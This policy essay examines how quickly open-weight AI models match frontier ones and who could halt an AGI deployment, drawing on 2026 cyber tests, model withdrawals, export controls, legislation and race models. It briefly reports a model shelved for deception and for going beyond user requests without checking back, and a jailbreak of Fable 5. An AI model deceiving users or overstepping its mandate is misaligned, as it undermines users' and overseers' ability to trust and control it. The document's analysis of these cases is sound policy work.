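The first range, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with basic security measures. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close without finishing. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. AISI gave no figure for Mythos 5. If Kimi's failed attempts cost about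 as much as its successful ones, then at three successes in ten attempts, the total cost per success would be only about $140.

The difference between three successes and two in ten attempts means nothing by itself. A model that would succeed 10% of the time in the long run gets three or more successes in ten attempts about 7% of the time, and a model that would succeed half the time gets two or fewer about 5% of the time. The true success rates could therefore be far apart in either direction. The models' average progress is more informative. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on Doing Life, Kimi reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. This supports AISI's conclusion that the two models are comparable, but it doesn't show that Kimi is better.

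The third range, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest. Its designers planted no route for an attacker, and a security review found none. Neither model got through it in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both got through it in tests that AISI reported the week before, which put the best closed models clearly ahead of Kimi. No open-weight model is known to have matched them on this range, so the length of the lag there is not yet known. Martin cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

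Moonshot's results moved from far behind to level between July and December, but the comparison also changed. In July, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the strongest US models of the day, while in December AISI compared K3's successor with a model that was already several months old. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" while open-weight models have become more capable.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
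|---|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
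| Cyber, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, December 2026 | about 4.5 months | Faisal |

### What a measured lag leaves out

All of these figures count from the date the leader released its model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the capability has taken eight months to spread. Followers also have their models before releasing them, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so they may reach the capability earlier than their release dates suggest. Outsiders can't tell how far the two delays cancel out. They do know that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models well ahead of their public ones, so the gap between the best existing model and the best open-weight model is probably larger than the table suggests.

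The figures also depend on whether developers publish their models' weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept those of its larger Qwen3-Max private. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the lag of open-weight models would grow even if Chinese developers stayed as close to the leaders as before. The lag between closed rivals matters more for estimating how soon a second organisation could build an AGI. Ho and colleagues put the leading companies only months apart in late 2025, and the lag between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was a matter of weeks.

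AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes Doing Life might fail against a company whose security team notices it at step five, so the results may overstate how dangerous the models are. This matters less for the lag, because both models face the same simplified test, though one could still be much better at avoiding detection.

Cyber ability may also be a poor guide to other abilities, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about them. There is a little evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks.

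A model distilled from a leader's outputs does not overtake the leader's model, so a company that relied on distillation would stay some months behind indefinitely and would slow down if the leader did. The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results in July. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of it. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary tests but do badly on cyber ones.

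This is a conjecture about how Moonshot trained the model, and the December results count somewhat against it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on whole network attacks three months after Kimi K3 had done poorly, even though Anthropic's filters would have kept most examples of that work out of reach. So Moonshot may well have trained that skill on its own. But AISI did not repeat the tests on software flaws, where Kimi K3 had been weakest, so the explanation could still be right about those. A company that copies and an independent company with less compute would both be expected to lag steadily by several months, so we can't tell from the figures which Moonshot is.

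### Months for large followers, years for small ones

The companies in these comparisons are already training large models when the leader releases a new one, rather than waiting for the cost of last year's model to fall.

Some rivals seem to need less compute than average progress in methods would explain. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many. Even the fastest rate of progress considered earlier, 6.7 times a year, would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.5 between the two releases.

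Several things could account for the rest. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, so the real ratio may be smaller. Moonshot may have used outputs from stronger models, or tuned Kimi to the tests the index uses. It may also have better methods than average, since US controls on chip exports to China give it a strong reason to economise on compute. Whatever the explanation, a follower with much less compute than the leader has sometimes come close within half a year, at least on tests.

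Once a large follower has published its weights, small organisations only have to pay to run the model, which can be cheap. In AISI's July tests, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Owning the hardware to run the largest open-weight models is still expensive, but people can rent it or use smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models.

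The number of organisations able to train an AGI could therefore stay small for years while the number able to use one grew within months. If even one company published its model's weights, everyone else would get access sooner. In 2026 at least three companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, published the weights of models that were close to the most capable.

### Would the lag be the same for AGI?

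One case so far resembles the arrival of a much stronger system. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely done so, about as quickly as open-weight models had matched earlier advances.

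Faster research at the leading companies has not lengthened the lag so far either. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before since October 2025. Suppose an open-weight developer was six months behind then and kept improving at the old pace. By October 2026 it would have reached a level that Anthropic had passed in January 2026, and comparing release dates would show a nine-month lag. Estimates from autumn 2026 range from four and a half to seven months. The followers have apparently sped up too, either by using AI themselves or by learning from the leaders' models. Alternatively, the leaders' advantage may have grown among their unreleased models, which outsiders cannot measure.

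Followers could study and query most of the models they caught up with, and they knew roughly what they were aiming for. The first developers of an AGI might use it only internally, and that difference would matter more than either speed or cost. Rivals would have no outputs to learn from and might not even know the AGI existed. Meanwhile, it could do research for its owner alone. The lag might then be much longer than any in the table.

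Other conditions would favour the followers. The leading closed companies have similar budgets and largely similar methods. A rival a few weeks behind hardly needs the leader's outputs, because it will soon reach the same point by itself. Keeping an AGI internal would therefore delay Moonshot or DeepSeek more than it would delay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Past lags suggest that if an AGI's developers release it, a rival developer of closed models would produce a second one within weeks or months, and an open-weight one would appear within about a year. These lags are a poor guide to how quickly rivals would match an AGI kept inside the company, because every measured lag began with a release.

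## Can the first developers be stopped from deploying it?

Normally the developer alone decides when to release a model, and rivals can start learning from the model once it is released. The developer's board or staff, a regulator, a court, or a government with emergency powers might overrule the developer. How much each can do depends on the stage of deployment.

There was little evidence about this until 2026, when Anthropic restricted one of its models to selected partners, the US government forced two others offline, and OpenAI cancelled a release shortly before it was due. Nobody has established that any of these models was an AGI, but AGI may no longer be hypothetical. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*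 (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI reports that its staff had used the model for weeks before the launch. If Brockman is right, the first developers of an AGI used it internally and then sold it, and no American statute required them to get permission for either step.

### Developers that hold back

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, the company thought the model's skill at finding security flaws made it too risky to distribute widely. It gave access only to invited companies and institutions through Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia.

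On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. An older, weaker model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic had kept the strongest cyber abilities from the public, but selected customers had access to the model throughout the two months.

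OpenAI went further that summer and interrupted work inside the company. In July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

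The company gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI had stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

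These measures did not keep Astra from the market for long. OpenAI concluded that the model met its critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The launch on 3 September was limited at first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

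OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful for long jobs, but it can also make the model carry on when it should stop and ask.

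A developer can therefore hold a model back at any stage before it publishes the weights, including during training, without anyone else's agreement. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It also gave up very little of its lead. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

OpenAI seems to accept that release is too late to make the decision. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI hopes to eventually reach the standard of a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

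### Would self-interest make developers careful?

Rohin Shah expected developers to behave roughly like this. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he estimated about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. One of his reasons was that the institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail disastrously, and he thought researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. He gave fairness as an example. After people noticed that AI systems were treating groups unfairly, much research followed, although companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime. Shah thought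 they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

He found it hard to imagine an AI deceiving people disastrously before anyone had caught an earlier system deceiving people. The GPT-6.1 Astra case fits this well, since OpenAI's tests detected deception and the company withheld the model. The July case fits less well, because OpenAI's tests missed those failures and staff found them only because the model was already in use inside the company.

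The usual reply is that fear of extinction restrains only those who think that a particular release might cause it. Suppose a developer expects to gain *B* from a release, would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at *p*. If it looks only to its own interest, it goes ahead when

B > pL

Shah's argument implies that *L* is enormous for every developer. But each developer estimates *p* for itself, and even if its staff badly want to live, a company convinced that its system is safe will release it.

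Developers disagree in public about whether safety requires them to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the two companies were talking about different models and safeguards, so both could have been right.

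Disagreement matters more as the number of developers grows. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose five developers each have a system that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has an 80% chance of recognising this. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its system is about 67%. Sharing evidence and tests would make their judgements more alike and bring the chance of a release closer to 20%. The developer that deploys first will still tend to be one that underestimates the danger, because the more worried ones have stopped to check.

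Shah's argument is also weaker for harms short of extinction. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, patients suffer most of the harm while the developer keeps most of the revenue. Rivalry also weakens the incentive to be careful. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Self-interest probably makes developers careful about dangers they can see and believe in, but they are harder to restrain when they overlook or doubt a danger.

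### Scientists, staff and boards

Employees of the first developers may see a danger that their managers discount. In 1945, some scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb tried to stop the US government from using it on Japan without warning.

Seven of them, at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, finished the Franck Report on 11 June. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. They argued that the United States could not stay ahead for long by keeping secrets, since the basic science was widely known, or by buying up the world's uranium. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.) Safety would then depend on an international agreement, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach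 one. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of many nations.

The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition went through the Army, where General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

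The scientists failed partly because the decision was not theirs to make. The government owned the bomb and the factories that made it, the country was at war, and secrecy rules kept the signatories from appealing to the public. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, and few opposed all military use. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of them that July, 15% favoured using the bomb in the most militarily effective way, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, and 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States.

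The atomic bomb is a good comparison for AGI if a state builds the first one, especially in wartime. It is a much weaker comparison if a private company does, because a government can overrule a company, whereas nobody could overrule the US government in 1945. AI researchers can also resign, talk to journalists or go to a competitor, and a company would struggle to replace many of them at once. A test explosion showed the physicists what the weapon did, but AI developers often can't agree on whether a model is dangerous. Dropping a bomb is also irreversible, while a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch a model off, so employees who fail to prevent a launch may still persuade the company to withdraw the model afterwards.

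Staff have used their leverage at least once, though to undo a board's decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute was not about the release of a particular model, it showed that a board with full legal authority may be unable to use that authority against the staff. Many OpenAI employees owned a stake in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed. That stake would also give them a reason to want an AGI on sale.

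Boards have since gained somewhat clearer powers. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the directors. These arrangements give people who don't run the product the power to refuse deployment. But those people still depend on management to tell them what a model can do, and the company may have been using an AGI internally for weeks before they are asked to decide.

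### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days later the administration used compulsion against Anthropic.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, called officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying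 and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. It did not directly tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, describes the measure as the first export control on specific AI models.

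The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company later tested eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom it had shown the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research.

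The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

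Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and report them to the government;
- to set aside staff and compute for joint research;
- to work with other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

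None of these gives the government a formal veto, but the episode may have come close to creating one in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

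A government can evidently stop the public deployment of a leading model within a day, even when the developer objects and the model has hundreds of millions of potential users. It helped that the developer was an American company that ran the models on servers it controlled and, as Bove notes, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The drawback of acting so fast was that officials relied on a report whose significance experts disputed. The order also came three days after the release, so it cut a deployment short rather than preventing one.

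### How far export powers reach

The letter's legal basis was weaker than its effect suggests. It used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and immediately, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, an export official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to.

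Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the technology is released, and a user who reads a model's answers never sees its weights or code. The government could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, this argument is unpersuasive because the same rule does not treat handing over a finished program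 as a deemed export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority at least plausible on its face. He too doubted that it covered remote use, noting that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. He thought the authority applied most clearly to the weights themselves, since they are the technology.

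An export control on model weights would not affect ordinary customers, but it would affect foreign researchers inside the company, and losing them could slow an AGI project a great deal. American staff could still use the model. Export law governs who may have access to a system, so a developer with enough American employees could legally keep an AGI running internally.

It is also a poor tool once a developer has published the weights, because the export rules make an exception for widely distributed software.

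According to the Harvard essay, emergency powers are an even shakier basis than export law for controlling a model like Fable. The president can declare a national emergency and restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the US Treasury has already used such powers to cut Russia off from some cloud services. But Congress has barred controls of this kind on "informational materials", and the existing emergency order on information technology is aimed at imports from foreign adversaries. Emergency powers and export law both focus on foreigners, and neither was designed to stop an American company from using its own system at home.

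### Laws in force and bills before Congress

Among the laws already passed, the European Union's AI Act contains the strongest power to remove a model. It does not require approval before release, but a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training, and must assess and reduce its risks. From August 2026, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover if it refuses. The Act covers only the European market, so a company could keep an AGI out of Europe and go on using it in California. Research before a model reaches the market is exempt, but Kwon and Casper read the Act as possibly covering an AGI at work inside a European office.

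California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works through disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents, and publish a risk summary with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a subject few other laws mention. The law gives no official the power to forbid a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives some force to companies' voluntary promises. But investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in the summer of 2026, so a fine of that size would not weigh heavily in a decision about AGI.

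SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models needed. The threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced systems, but it may already exclude some of them, and it would exclude an AGI trained with fewer operations.

New York's RAISE Act nearly went further. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

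In August, after a series of security incidents at AI companies, some members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in when the government could step in.

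| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Can it block a release? | Does it reach use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn in Europe | Arguably, for systems put into service in Europe |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | Through reports on risk only |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Through disclosure only |
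| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, advanced models need approval first | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, through evaluators inside companies and limits on capability growth |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the improvised vetting of summer 2026 a regular procedure. Under it, Fable 5 would have been examined before 9 June. But if developers need approval only for release, one that expects a refusal can keep its AGI in the laboratory and let it do research there, and the licence requirement could even encourage this.

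The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn of an AGI that had no customers, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, so they would have to pay for some of the harm that Shah's argument leaves out. The bill has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

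### Asking a court to stop development

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

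An injunction against development would go further than any law now in force in the United States, because it would apply before training finished and so might leave no AGI to use internally. California judges can forbid unfair practices under these laws, but plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property. That is hard when the main harm lies in the future, although the state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement by diverting its resources to respond to a practice. Plaintiffs must then persuade a judge that developing these models is legally unfair. Executives' warnings help to show that the companies knew of the risk, but the same executives say that the benefits justify going ahead. A judge may also decline to rule on a matter of economic policy that seems better suited to a legislature.

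Courts can also protect a deployment. Legion Legaltech sued the government over the June order eleven days after Fable 5 went offline, arguing among other things that the model's answers were informational materials the government had no authority to restrict. The controls ended a week later. If a government tried to keep an AGI off the market for years, the developer would have the time and money to bring a stronger case, and the doubts about export law would matter much more than they did in June.

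Public Citizen's suit could in principle stop five of the companies most likely to build an AGI first. But an injunction would not bind Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which were only months behind those five.

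## Does holding back help if others will follow?

Every company that held a model back in 2026 had rivals a few weeks or months behind it. A developer in that position can tell itself that if it doesn't deploy a system, someone else will. By that reasoning, a developer that holds back only loses income and its say in how people use the system.

People sometimes claim, without checking, that someone else will go ahead if they don't. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Companies justify selling hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates by saying that China would otherwise offer the same deal, even though China can't make the chips.

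For AGI the claim has better support, since followers have matched most leading models within a year. But how much later they follow and how careful they are also matter. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping build cyber exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models' safeguards did. A careful company might take this as a reason to deploy first, though deploying first would not have kept GLM-5.2 off the market.

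### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Suppose *n* developers could each deploy a dangerous AGI, and each does so with probability *p*. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one deploys it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 23% for five developers and 92% for fifty. That is why Bensinger could treat the claim that at least one of fifty large AI companies would use a dangerous AGI as a modest one. Even if each company had only a 1.4% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 50%.

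The same arithmetic gives the chance that no one deploys if one developer holds back. If one of five refuses, the chance that the other four all refuse too is 0.95^4, or 81%. If one of fifty refuses, the chance that all the others do is 8%. "Someone else will" is therefore a weak excuse among five cautious developers and a fairly good one among fifty. It is also a good excuse among five reckless developers, because if each of the other four has a 50% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 94%.

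Repeated decisions have the same effect as extra developers. If five developers each reconsider every year, they make fifty decisions in ten years, which brings the probability back to 92%.

Real developers' decisions aren't independent, because they read the same research, hire from one another and may answer to the same regulator. Suppose a regulator holds everyone back 90% of the time, and when it fails, each developer goes ahead with probability one half. Each developer still has a 5% chance of deploying, but the chance that at least one deploys is now about 10%, whether there are five developers or fifty. A shared safety test has a similar effect, though if it wrongly passes a dangerous system, all of them may deploy. Most regulators have authority in only one country, however, so the original formula applies again, with governments in place of companies.

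### Correcting for the unilateralist's curse

Under the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for all, a developer can wrongly go ahead without being reckless or greedy. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, all agents want what is best for everyone. Each agent estimates an initiative's true value, V, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

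An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. It should ask what the initiative is probably worth if no other agent favours it, since that is when the agent's decision matters. In one example from the paper, a sole agent should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. For an AGI developer, this would mean treating its rivals' hesitation as evidence about its own system.

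Agents can also hand over the decision, for instance to a majority vote or an existing institution. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who stopped work on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming. But the microbiologists expected to resume within a year or so, and no company stood to lose a market worth billions in the meantime.

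Deferring to the group would sometimes have been a mistake. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissenters have brought about much progress, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse works in reverse when any party can veto a project, because the most pessimistic party then decides. A rule that every developer must agree before anyone deploys an AGI could therefore keep a safe and useful one out of use. That mistake is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall published weights.

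### What competition does to caution

*p* is fixed in the formulas so far, but rivals can make each other less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among *n* teams. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

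Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when

se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

If this gives a number above 1, teams take every precaution. When µ and *e* are both 1, safety is 1/2 for two teams, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and 1/5 for five teams, which means an 80% chance. Lowering the enmity *e* to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

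More information makes the race more dangerous in this example. If all the teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because a leader with a close rival knows it must cut corners to stay ahead. The public tests that show how close Moonshot is to Anthropic could likewise add to the pressure on Anthropic.

In the model, if one of five teams drops out, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%, but if one of two drops out, the race ends. However, the model stops at the first AGI, and the winner gets everything. If several companies build AGI within months of each other, coming first may be worth less, and the pressure to cut corners may be weaker.

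A newer model lets companies slow down without dropping out. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, while an early arrival improves a company's chance of a commercial prize. A company accepts one more month of delay only if slowing down reduces the total hazard by at least

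Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this is 8.3% per month. Under a rule that binds all three, it is only *r*, or 0.25%, because they share the whole hazard and nobody gains a head start.

Gan then makes one company slow down and calculates how the others respond. All three start with 50% of their compute in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

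| Share of compute the restrained company spends on capability research | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
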